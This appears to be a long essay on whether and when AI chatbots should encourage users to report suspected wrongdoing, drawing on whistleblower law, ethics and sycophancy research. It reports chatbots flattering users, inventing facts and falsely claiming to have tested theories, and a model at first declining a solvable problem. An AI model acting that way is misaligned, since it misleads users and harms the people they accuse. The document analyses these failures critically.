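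The text also allows a person to report "reasonable suspicions", which is consistent with requiring grounds for belief if we separate what the driver saw from what he concludes. He needs grounds to believe that his colleague emptied drums into the ditch, but he may merely suspect that this was illegal. According to the preamble, a person who makes an honest mistake is still protected, but one who reports unsubstantiated rumours or hearsay is not.

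Going public carries extra conditions. The person must first have reported to an authority, with or without telling the employer, and have seen no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. Otherwise, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that there may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for instance because officials are involved. As in the UK, the extra conditions mostly concern whether the person had alternatives to going public, and the required belief in the information stays the same.

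The Directive also protects people accused in a report. They keep the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard, and authorities must protect their identity during an investigation. Member states must penalise anyone who knowingly reports false information and provide for compensation for the damage. A user who reports a falsehood because a chatbot convinced him of it would escape those penalties, since he believes it is true, but his report would harm the accused person just as much.

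### The United States

The United States has many whistleblower laws. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its section on retaliation, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, covers employees of publicly traded companies. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that the reported conduct violates one of several federal fraud laws, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule or a federal law against defrauding shareholders. The employee may report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with the power to investigate.

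The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, and it requires the same reasonable belief in each case. It does not protect disclosures to the press. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), a federal appeals court refused to protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

American courts also require both that the employee actually holds the belief and that the belief is reasonable. According to *Michael Gale v. U.S. Department of Labor*, a 2010 appeal, every other federal appeals court to consider the question had done the same. The National Law Review reports that in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a Labor Department review board compared the employee with a reasonable person in the same circumstances and with "the same training and experience". An accountant's belief about a strange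 entry in the books is therefore judged more strictly than a receptionist's.

The rulings set different standards for reasonable belief. A passage from a 2021 appeal, which the legal research service Alexi reproduces, requires that a reasonable person in the employee's position "would have believed" there was a violation. In another ruling, which the National Law Review describes, it was enough that a reasonable employee *could* believe it. The second standard is easier to meet, since reasonable people often disagree about the same evidence.

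A claim can still fail the objective half of the test. In February 2026, a federal judge dismissed an Olympus executive's suit under a different statute, which covers federal contracts, because he had not alleged an objectively reasonable belief in gross mismanagement (Bloomberg Government, *Olympus Defeats Retaliation Suit by VA Contracts Whistleblower*, 2026).

### A lower bar for child abuse

Laws on child abuse set a lower bar for reporting, and every US state requires certain professionals to report suspected abuse. In California, these include teachers, doctors and social workers, who must report when they know of abuse or reasonably suspect it. The state's penal code doesn't require certainty. Suspicion is reasonable if a reasonable person in a similar position could suspect abuse from the facts, drawing on training and experience where appropriate.

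The professional must telephone the police or a child welfare agency as soon as practicable and send a written report within 36 hours. Failing to report is a crime, but a professional who reports as the law requires is immune from liability even if the suspicion proves wrong. A neighbour may also report, but loses immunity if they knowingly or recklessly make a false report.

There are good reasons for the lower bar. A small child can seldom report anything, and a teacher may see only one bruise or hear one odd remark, so requiring teachers to believe the whole story before reporting would leave many children unprotected. The report also goes to trained investigators, not the public. But most investigations in the United States do not confirm abuse, and the families still have to go through them.

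A chatbot should not apply this bar to every worrying claim. A teacher who describes a pupil's bruises needs to know that the law may require her to report them. The retired man with the flickering lights has no such duty, and his suspicion doesn't involve a child in danger that only he can see.

| Law and recipient | Belief required | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK: employer, or lawyer giving advice | Reasonable belief that the report is in the public interest and the information tends to show a listed wrong | None |
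| UK: prescribed regulator | As above, plus reasonable belief that the information and any allegation are substantially true | Reasonable belief that the matter is within the regulator's remit |
| UK: anyone else, including the press | Same as for a regulator | No personal gain; one of three reasons for going further; reasonable in all the circumstances |
| UK: anyone else, exceptionally serious wrong | Same as for a regulator | No personal gain; reasonable in all the circumstances |
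| EU: employer or public authority | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and within the law's scope | Information acquired through work |
| EU: the public | Same as for an authority | No appropriate action on an earlier report, or grounds to fear public danger, retaliation or an ineffective response |
| US, Sarbanes-Oxley: supervisor, federal agency or Congress | Reasonable belief that the conduct violates specified fraud laws or rules | Covered employee |
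| US, Sarbanes-Oxley: the press | Not protected | Not applicable |
| California, child abuse: police or child welfare agency | Reasonable suspicion | Listed professionals must report promptly; others may |

### Bok, De George and Davis

The law settles when a worker deserves protection. Whether the worker *should* speak is a separate question, and three philosophers have given influential answers.

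Sissela Bok, in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), finds three elements in whistleblowing, each with its own obligations. The whistleblower dissents from what the organisation is doing, breaches loyalty to it and accuses particular people. A dissenter should get the facts right and consider whether the public has a stake in them. Because reporting outside breaches loyalty, he should try internal channels first, unless there is no time or the people who run them are part of the problem. Because an accusation can ruin someone, he owes the accused fairness.

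The usual objection to Bok's requirements concerns loyalty. Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that people can't owe loyalty to a company, because it exists to make money and will drop an employee when that is profitable. If he is right, the driver has no disloyalty to excuse when he goes outside the firm. Bok's other two requirements would still apply, because the colleague in the photographs could be wrongly accused even if nobody owes the company loyalty.

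In *Business Ethics* (1982), Richard De George argues that an employee is permitted to blow the whistle if the company will do serious harm, he has reported this to his immediate superior, and he has exhausted the remaining internal procedures, up to the board if necessary. Two more conditions make it a duty. He must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change and is worth the risk to himself.

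Gene James and other critics replied that these conditions are too demanding. In a large organisation, the evidence is often spread among different people and places. The driver has seen the drums and the ditch, but the discharge permit is in the manager's office, and the results of any water tests are somewhere else. If everyone who has part of the evidence waits until they have enough to convince an outsider, nobody reports, and the people best placed to supply the rest may be the ones with something to hide. Exhausting every internal procedure also gives those people time to hide it.

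De George has a partial defence, because he requires documents only for a duty to report. A driver with incomplete evidence may still be *permitted* to report. But a worker who hears that he has no duty until he has proof may reasonably conclude that he should keep quiet.

The graded legal tests seem a better answer to the problem of workers seeing only part of the evidence. They let a worker take what they have to someone who can obtain the rest, such as an environmental regulator with the power to inspect the site and demand the permit. A newspaper's readers have no such powers, so the problem is a strong argument against requiring proof before a report to a regulator, but a much weaker one against requiring it before publication.

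In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis points out that De George's theory fits poorly with celebrated cases such as Roger Boisjoly's. Boisjoly, an engineer, had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, but he testified after it had broken up and killed its crew, so he could not have been preventing that harm. Davis thinks the duty to blow the whistle comes from *complicity* in the wrong. In his view, people must reveal what they know from their work if they belong to the organisation voluntarily, believe that it is doing serious moral wrong, and believe that their own work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. These beliefs must be both justified and true.

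Davis's theory gives the driver a strong reason to speak if he delivers the chemicals that end up in the ditch. It gives none to a passing dog walker who sees the same thing, even if she is the only witness willing to come forward. Davis could fairly reply that she has an ordinary duty to prevent harm, but then complicity would explain only some duties to report, not most. The requirement of truth is also awkward as guidance, because the driver has no way to check whether his belief is true beyond checking whether it is justified.

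### From whistleblower to adviser

A whistleblower usually has inside access, obligations to the organisation and something to lose. A chatbot has none of these, and many of its users lack them too.

The law trusts workers in large part because of their access. The driver knows what normally happens in the yard and which drums hold rinse water. A chatbot lacks that experience, although it may know more than he does about the chemical on the label. It makes sense for a model to give his observations considerable weight while examining his conclusions. But a model that finds his account convincing is not a second witness, because it has only read his statement.

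A worker who could lose his job for speaking has a strong incentive to check his claim first, which gives others some reason to take him seriously. A chatbot risks nothing by encouraging him, so its encouragement gives them no such reason. The worker also bears the risk. De George's final condition weighs the chance of success against the danger to the whistleblower, and a model can't do that for a driver whose rent and family it has no information about. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had a "moral obligation" to escalate, which was wrong even on De George's theory because Brooks had no documents that would have convinced an impartial observer.

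Obligations to the employer mostly don't apply, because a chatbot owes the plating company no loyalty and the retired man has no manager to approach first. For an insider like the driver, though, reporting internally first can affect his legal protection if he later goes to the press. An adviser who ignores this could leave him without that protection. The adviser should tell him about it without implying that his employer is entitled to hear first.

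The idea of complicity also applies to a model that has invented part of the premise, because the model has contributed to a possible false accusation. If contributing to a wrong creates a responsibility to reveal it, then in the retired man's case the model should reveal where the theory about the power grid came from.

The legal tests can badly mislead someone advising a person outside the organisation. According to the preamble to the EU's law, ordinary bystanders need no protection from retaliation at work, because nobody has that kind of power over them. The retired man therefore falls outside every whistleblower test in the table, yet if he saw somebody cutting through the fence of an electrical substation, he should ring the police at once. The driver might meet the test for reporting to a regulator and still have good reasons to wait. A model that encouraged exactly the reports that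 whistleblowing law protects would give both men bad advice.

Some of these norms also apply to an AI adviser. Like a tribunal, it should separate what the user saw from what the user infers. Fairness to the accused matters at least as much, because a chatbot that encourages accusations too readily will repeat the mistake with many users. The choice of recipient should still depend on the evidence, because recipients differ in what they can check and in how much damage a false report to them would do. This does not settle how much evidence each recipient requires.

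An AI may be more like the person a whistleblower goes to for advice than like the whistleblower. UK law lets a worker take a suspicion to a lawyer before he is ready to assert that an allegation is true. The EU's Directive requires member states to provide free, independent advice on procedures, on protection from retaliation and on the rights of the person accused. Such an adviser helps the worker understand his position and leaves the accusation to him. A chatbot can give some of this help, but a user shouldn't assume that the conversation has the same legal protection as one with a lawyer.

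### Can a belief that rests on a chatbot's word be reasonable?

No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to decide this. The closest is a dispute over mouldy cheese, reported in the Law Gazette. A worker who said her employer had dismissed her for whistleblowing used ChatGPT to write her statement and submissions. Her written case was mostly on point, but her oral arguments were vague, and the judge had "a strong feeling" that she did not understand her own claim. He was commenting on how she presented the case, not on why she had believed there was wrongdoing.

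Existing law allows a whistleblower's belief to rest on someone else's word. Dr Soh relied on what her students told her. In a case appealed in 2024, the original tribunal had thought a worker was likely to show a reasonable belief because a regulator had advised him (National Archives, 2024).

The most useful recent case is Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce, which a California appeals court decided in December 2025. Contreras had read an official FAQ and concluded that it was illegal to pay him less than colleagues doing similar work. He was wrong, because the law covers only pay differences based on gender, race or ethnicity (Ettinger, 2025, *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*). The jury still found for him, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because of his mistake about the law. The appeals court reversed the judge's decision,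 holding that the evidence supported the jury's finding of reasonable cause (CDF Labor Law, 2025).

A chatbot's answer about the law could plausibly serve the same purpose as that official list. If the driver asks whether emptying drums into a ditch is illegal, gets a confident yes and finds similar wording on the regulator's website, a tribunal might well call his belief reasonable even if an obscure exemption makes the dumping legal. A chatbot's answer alone is weaker support than an official page, because chatbot companies warn users that their products make mistakes. But the test takes into account that a lorry driver has no legal training.

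Claims about what happened are different. Dr Soh's students had heard the lecturer themselves, but a chatbot that blames a foreign contractor for a pensioner's flickering lights has witnessed nothing, so its statement adds no information that could tend to show anything. The pensioner's log is information, but it shows only when the lights flickered. A tribunal would probably find any belief in a foreign attack sincere but unreasonable, and under EU law it would look much like unsubstantiated rumour.

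Brooks is the hard case, because ChatGPT claimed to have tested his theory. He had no training in cryptography, he kept asking whether any of this was real, and he was using a popular product from a well-known company. He may not have been more careless than another person with the same education would have been in the same conversation. But the claim was extraordinary, and the only evidence for it came from the program that had helped him think of it. A reasonable person would probably want an independent test before believing it, even without knowing how to run one. A belief like his may become more reasonable as chatbots become more reliable.

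The other half of the test can also cause trouble, because someone who sends a polished report he can't explain may struggle to show that he believed what it said, rather than just trusting that the chatbot had got it right. The judge in the cheese case had a similar worry about a claim that had already reached a hearing.

Even if Brooks's belief was reasonable, ChatGPT's encouragement was not justified. The reasonable-belief test compares him with someone who had the same information, which included a false claim that the tests had worked. A developer who defended the advice by citing Brooks's reasonable belief would be making a circular argument, because the chatbot had supplied the grounds for that belief. An insider's honest belief can support an adviser's encouragement only to the extent that it has grounds the adviser did not supply.

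## Checking the premise before advising a report

Before a chatbot encourages a report, it needs to know which parts of the story the user brought to the conversation and which parts the conversation added. It can find out in five steps:

1. Split the story into claims that could each be true or false separately. "My clinic is committing fraud" contains one claim about what the clinic charged, another about what treatment it gave and a third about what somebody intended.
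2. Label each claim by its *provenance*, or where it came from. Either the user saw it, a document records it, somebody told the user, the user inferred it, the model inferred it, or the model invented it.
3. Remove whatever rests only on the model, along with anything the user has since concluded from it.
4. Look for an innocent explanation that fits everything left.
5. Name the cheapest check outside the conversation that could tell the innocent explanation from the guilty one, counting risk to the user as part of the cost.

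An AI should check the premise before advising a report because an invented detail can make an innocent explanation look naive. Old wiring is a good explanation for the retired man's flickering lights, but it seems weak next to a foreign contractor with a motive. Without the invented contractor, the wiring is the obvious thing to check.

The second step is the hardest for a model, because it may have lost the start of a long conversation or may mistake its own words for the user's. It is safer to search the transcript for the first message containing the claim and to ask the user how they first learned of it. If the retired man searches for "grid", he will find that the chatbot used the word first.

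### A billing clerk's suspicion

Suppose a billing clerk at a physiotherapy clinic has spent four evenings telling a chatbot about odd charges. In March, the clinic billed insurers $120 for each of 14 sessions that the appointment calendar marks as cancelled. She now believes the clinic is charging for treatment it never gave, and she asks whether to report it. By the fourth evening, her story consists of eight claims.

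| Claim | Provenance | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic billed for 14 sessions that its calendar marks as cancelled | Documented, in records she uses for her job | Yes |
| The therapist was away on two of those days | Seen by the clerk | Yes, for those two days |
| One of the patients had not attended since February | Heard from the patient by phone | Yes, as his account |
| Staff entered all 14 charges after the cancellations | Inferred by the chatbot from times she typed in | Yes, because she can compare the times herself |
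| The clinic is knowingly charging for treatment it never gave | Inferred by the clerk | Only as a suspicion |
| The fraud is worth about $20,000 a year | Inferred by the chatbot from one month's charges | No |
| Investigators recognise this billing code as a sign of fraud | Invented by the chatbot | No |
| The manager chose the code to hide the fraud | Inferred by the clerk from the invented claim | No |

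The chatbot inferred both the order of the entries and the annual total. Anyone with the clerk's records can confirm the order, but the total is unsupported. It multiplies $1,680 by 12, which assumes that the March charges were fraudulent and that every other month was the same. The claim about the manager is the easiest to miss, because the clerk reached it herself and will sincerely say so.

Several innocent explanations fit the remaining evidence. The software may bill regular appointments automatically, and someone may reverse the mistakes a month later. The patients may have switched to video sessions, so staff cancelled only the room. Or a new colleague may have entered cancellation fees under the treatment code, which isn't fraud, though the clinic would need to correct it. Video sessions fit badly with the account of the patient who says he had no treatment, although he could be misremembering.

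These explanations also came from the chatbot, so they need the same caution as its accusations. A model that tells the clerk "it's probably the software" has invented a fact in the clinic's favour. An innocent explanation is useful at this stage only for suggesting what to check. The easiest check here is April's list of corrections, which the clerk will process anyway. If the 14 charges appear there as reversals, she has much less reason for suspicion. If they don't, she can rule out a routine correction in April, but not the other two explanations.

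Her report may be better now that its most dramatic claims are gone. An insurer can look up 14 dated charges and ask the patients about them. If the report also included the invented claim about the billing code, an investigator who knew it was false might distrust the rest.

### Asking the same chatbot again

A check is independent if it could contradict the claim and its result doesn't depend on assumptions already made in the conversation. Asking again in the same chat, as Brooks did more than 50 times, isn't an independent check because the answer still depends on those assumptions.

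Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, returned to the chat logs of the 19 harmed users to measure this dependence. They estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another, and how quickly the effect faded. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than one reply. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker immediate effect on its later replies, but that effect took about two and a half replies to halve. Because the chatbot kept producing such messages, their effects accumulated and became the largest influence, on average roughly tripling the odds that a reply would endorse a delusion. The logs can't establish what caused the messages, only that some tend to follow others. Still, a user who asks "are you sure?" after three weeks is probably asking a model already swayed by its own earlier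 answers.

Longer conversations seem to make delusional replies more likely. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the same users and had newer models write the next reply in each. When they gave GPT-5.4 another 100 earlier messages, its rate of delusional replies rose by about four percentage points, even after they allowed for similar replies earlier in the conversation. With histories of up to 20 messages, the rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, about 50% for the older GPT-4o and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can be much better, but not all are. The researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong, so ordinary chats would produce much lower rates.

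Models are also less likely to correct a mistake when it is their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models the same errors, some as simple as one plus one is three, both in the user's message and in the model's own answer. The models often corrected the user's message but not their own answer. Tsui calls this gap a blind spot. For example, a model that fixed 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models encounter far more self-correction in training, so the gap is probably smaller in current systems.

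If a model is less critical of its own work, one remedy is to open a new chat and paste in only the claim. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this, arguing that the first answer in a conversation anchors everything after it. A new chat removes that anchor, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model's failure to find an error in a new chat is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true.

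A new chat may still draw on earlier ones if the chatbot's memory is on. *PersistBench* (2026) found that most models nearly always endorsed beliefs stored in memory, and that turning memory off reduced the problem substantially. Jain, Park and colleagues (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, then had several models answer requests for personal advice with and without a summary of each student's history. The summary raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. The clerk should therefore turn memory off before she asks again.

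### Leading questions, unreadable code and echoes

A second company's model is independent of the first conversation, but the user can still bias its answer by asking a leading question. Gemini gave Brooks a flattering answer when his prompt was leading, but estimated a near-zero chance that his claim was true when the prompt was neutral.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested which kinds of leading question reduce models' accuracy most. They put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models and suggested right or wrong answers in 21 wordings. In the most harmful wording, the prompt said "we think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, then asked "what do we think", and accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. The models were less swayed when the prompt attributed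 it to ChatGPT. Saying the answer was for a very important project made little difference, so a user can't fix a leading question by stressing the stakes.

Someone who has worked on a theory with a chatbot for weeks will naturally write "we". Writing that another chatbot suggested the theory would be more accurate and apparently safer.

Models tend to agree more when users say they have already decided what to do. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job. Many newer models resisted when the user sought agreement by adding "right?". But when the user said that the choice was already settled and then asked whether it was the better one, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with a neutral question, GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent model, agreed 28 points less often when the user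 added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on an answer. A clerk who writes "I've decided to report them. Is that the best thing to do?" is using the form that raised agreement.

Sounding unsure does not reliably keep a user from swaying a model. In the factual test, a hesitant claim swayed models least, but in the test of personal decisions, "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than "right?". The results may differ because of the questions, since a model can truthfully agree that either of two cat names might be better. The clerk needs to know both what happened and what to do. She would do best to leave out her opinion, describe the charges and the calendar, and ask what could explain the mismatch. Neither experiment tested advice about reporting, but a neutral question seems unlikely to do worse.

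If the same chatbot writes a test and decides what counts as passing, the program can print "key recovered" without recovering anything. The code can still look like the most objective check, especially when a laptop spends hours running it, as Brooks's did in Milton's account. A user who can't read the code needs a problem whose answer somebody else already knows, like the puzzles an expert sent Brooks.

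A second source can also repeat the first without anybody noticing. If the clerk tells a colleague about the charges and the colleague agrees that the clinic is cheating, there is still only one source. The same goes for a news story based on a forum post that the user wrote. Two patients who separately tell the clerk that they had no treatment in March are two sources, provided that she didn't suggest it to them.

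### A surprising claim that was true

After cases like Brooks's, a developer might be tempted to have its model treat any sufficiently astonishing claim as false. An obvious example would be an amateur's claim to have used a chatbot to break post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers.

In July 2026, that rule would have rejected a real discovery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. The researcher had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK depends. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice after about 60 hours of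 work, which cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

This superficially resembles Brooks's story, but outsiders could check the claim without trusting the model or the company. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis gave a mathematical proof and released a program that carries out the full attack. They made two public keys with HAWK's key generator, recovered a working secret key for each, and confirmed with HAWK's software that the recovered keys could sign messages. Each recovery took a few hours on one server. They tried this only on the smallest version, so the evidence for the larger ones is the proof and estimates of the computation required.

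Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it before publication. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the public announcement thanked them for helping to verify it. A cryptographer soon replied on the standards agency's mailing list that an independent check confirmed the result, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. Because they had good reason to hope the attack was wrong, their withdrawal is better evidence that it works than anything Anthropic published about its own model.

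An attack that nobody can run is much harder to confirm. The same model also found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack is far from practical to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Claude had at first declined to work on the problem, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A model's claim that something is impossible deserves no more trust than its claim that the user has made a breakthrough.

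Human experts had meanwhile proposed a more damaging attack on HAWK, but theirs failed. Their June 2026 paper did not claim that HAWK was broken, because the method relied on assumptions they had not yet tested. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes programming much of it in two days with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He finds it useful to have different companies' models check each other, but he also ran the method, which succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of HAWK and in none of 51 at twice the size. The 51 failures are weak evidence on their own, since even at the earlier rate he would have expected less than one success. The stronger evidence was that a number that determines how often the method fails had grown about 360-fold, far too fast for the attack to work at full size. The experts later acknowledged that one of their assumptions was invalid.

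A reader going by reputation would have backed the experts over the chatbot. An AI given an astonishing claim should therefore ask what result would convince someone who hopes the claim is false, and whether anyone has obtained it. For a broken cipher, that result is a secret key recovered from a public key that someone else made, and Brooks never had such a key.

### When the user cannot investigate

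This checking may seem wrong for a user in danger. A woman whose partner has threatened to kill her shouldn't have to sort her claims by where they came from or look for an innocent explanation, and collecting proof could get her hurt. People with less power also tend to have less access to documents, so demanding evidence is hardest on those who most need help.

The objection holds for the last two steps. If somebody may be in immediate danger, the model should direct the user to the emergency services and leave the checking to them. But the model can usually do the first three steps with what she has already written, so they require little or nothing from her. These steps still matter in an emergency, because if the chatbot has guessed that the partner owns a gun and she repeats this to the operator, the police may arrive prepared for the wrong situation.

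Gathering evidence can also harm people who are in no physical danger. If the clerk opens the files of patients whose bills she doesn't handle, the clinic's system may log it and alert her manager, and she may be breaking privacy law. The US privacy rule for health records lets her disclose patient information to an oversight agency or her own lawyer if she believes in good faith that the clinic has broken the law. That exception doesn't cover pasting patients' names into a chatbot. Secretly recording her manager would be a crime in California if the conversation was confidential. The lorry driver could trespass to collect water from the ditch, only for the sample to prove little because nobody can confirm where he filled the bottle.

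A model should therefore suggest only checks that use what the user is already allowed to see in their ordinary work or life. The clerk can note the dates of the charges and where the records are, without copying them. Asking her manager about the charges would be quick and might settle the matter, but it would also warn the person best placed to alter the records. If no check is safe, the model should tell her to leave the question open in any report and say what she doesn't know, since an insurer can demand files that she can't.

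The hardest users to advise are those who feel in danger because of something a chatbot told them. The retired man may write one night that the contractor's people are outside his house. A model shouldn't dismiss this, since someone may be there, and it shouldn't ask him to go and look. It can ask, much as an emergency operator would, whether he has seen or heard anyone or is inferring it from the lights.

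## Setting how much evidence each kind of report needs

How much evidence a report needs depends on how much harm a false report or a failure to report would do, and who would suffer it. A caller who smells gas doesn't need to be sure, because a false alarm wastes an hour of an engineer's time, while an unreported leak may kill people. Someone who gives a newspaper the name of a supposed thief needs to be much surer, because a mistake could ruin an innocent person.

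### What each error costs

An unfounded report can get the user fired, and if it doesn't meet the legal test for reports to that recipient, he may have no claim against his employer. False-reporting laws rarely apply to someone who believes what he reports, but a user who starts to doubt the chatbot and sends the letter anyway loses that defence. He can also lose credibility with the people he most needs to persuade. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in most phones and cars, ban and publicly ridicule anyone who reports a security flaw that an AI made up. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, restated that policy in a January 2026 blog post.

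The accused can suffer even if the report never becomes public, because investigators may question them, their bank or their employer. Even Bob Dole, a former US Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, was once the subject of a false money-laundering report.

Missed reports leave little evidence, but indirect signs suggest that many people with good claims never learn where to take them. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, opened 19% more inquiries in 2025 than in 2024. The office's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits greater public awareness, and attributes part of the rise in complaints to people who discovered the office through AI tools. In iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, the president of the commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, says a chatbot can tell a dismissed worker within minutes that the tribunal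 exists, what she must show and that she has 21 days to apply. He calls this a win for access to justice, but also warns that chatbots invent facts to support weak claims.

### Overloaded regulators, ombudsmen and courts

Recipients spend time on worthless reports as well as sound ones, because somebody has to read a claim before deciding that it is worthless. Several public bodies have published figures on complaints that people prepared with AI. These figures are the best available evidence of how AI advice affects the bodies that receive reports, although few of the complaints allege crimes and many users had probably decided to complain before they opened a chatbot.

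The clearest case of misdirection comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data but has no power over private companies or national authorities. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), complaints outside its remit rose from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025, which it links to AI tools that may send people to the wrong place. Admissible complaints rose only from 108 to 133. The EDPS answered all the misdirected complaints, which rose from about five for each admissible one to about 20.

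The Ombudsman's figures are more mixed. New complaints rose by 1,226, or 54%, to 3,490, and those outside the office's mandate rose by 62%. The office opened nearly 80 more inquiries than in 2024, or about one for every 16 extra complaints, compared with about one for every five or six complaints in 2024. This rough comparison suggests that the extra complaints were weaker on average, but some were good, and a filter that kept them all out would have lost the good ones.

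The Fair Work Commission expected its workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years (Fair Work Commission, *Publication of exposure draft GenAI Guidance Note*, 2026). The Commission counted 44,039 cases in the first ten months of the financial year, almost as many as in the whole of the previous year (The Next Web, *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*, 2026). It also made a preliminary finding that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases use AI to prepare their claims (Shannon and Rothfield, *Drowning in dismissal claims*, 2026).

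The Commission also studied how AI affects the decision to file (summarised in Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Chatbots make applicants more confident about going ahead by giving them a set of steps and an assessment of their chances, and sycophantic or invented answers may strengthen their belief in their own case. AI also removes some of the effort that used to make people give up before filing. That effort spared the tribunal some weak claims, but it also stopped some people with strong ones.

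Other bodies report extra work per case as well as more cases. Ireland's data protection regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45%. Its commissioner said AI had added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork (*Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, Irish Examiner, 2026). The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service reviewed a small sample of cases and found that AI had written or heavily shaped up to a third of people's replies to its initial assessments. Some cited laws that don't exist. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, describes paid representatives sending replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page decision. He also says that AI helps vulnerable people explain themselves, and that the problem is not yet major for the sector.

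It is harder to show that AI caused the increases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. Shah and Levy found a similar rise, and more motions per case, in a separate study described in 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy's data can't establish AI as the cause. That seems right, since many other things changed in those years. The Australian research is stronger on this point because it examined applicants' use of AI directly.

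### The end of curl's bug bounty

Bad reports can overload a recipient that also receives reports of real dangers, as happened to the software project curl. In 2019, curl began paying people who found security flaws, and this *bug bounty* led to 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards. Over 15% of reports were real in earlier years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in flaws that chatbots had invented. Many of these people seemed to think they were helping.

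Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each real flaw it finds. At the earlier rate of 15%, the figure is 10 to 80 hours. Some members of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and by April reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the confirmed share had returned to 15% to 16%, although nearly every report now involved AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent reports just hoping for money. AI tools had also become much better at finding real flaws, and the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

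The reports had improved, but the curl project was still overloaded because their number had doubled since 2025. It then refused all security reports throughout July. Stenberg's announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026), warned that emailing the security address would not work either. Anyone who found a serious flaw on 2 July had no official way to report it for a month. The pause seems to have gone well. No emergency arose, and in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained from it, though he couldn't yet be sure.

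Curl's experience suggests that it isn't enough for a model to avoid unfounded reports. When a recipient has more reports than it can handle, a well-founded report about a trivial flaw can delay one about a dangerous flaw. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg says AI tools are still bad at judging how severe a flaw is, although he adds that people are too.

### Why more reports can carry less information

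In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts modeled how excessive reporting can defeat its own purpose. He studied American banks, which must send reports of suspicious transactions to a government unit that passes them to law enforcement. In his model, a bank examines a transfer and sees an imperfect sign of whether it is money laundering. A short report can't convey how suspicious the transfer looked, so investigators learn little beyond the fact that the bank reported it. The government fines the bank if investigators later prove laundering that the bank failed to report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

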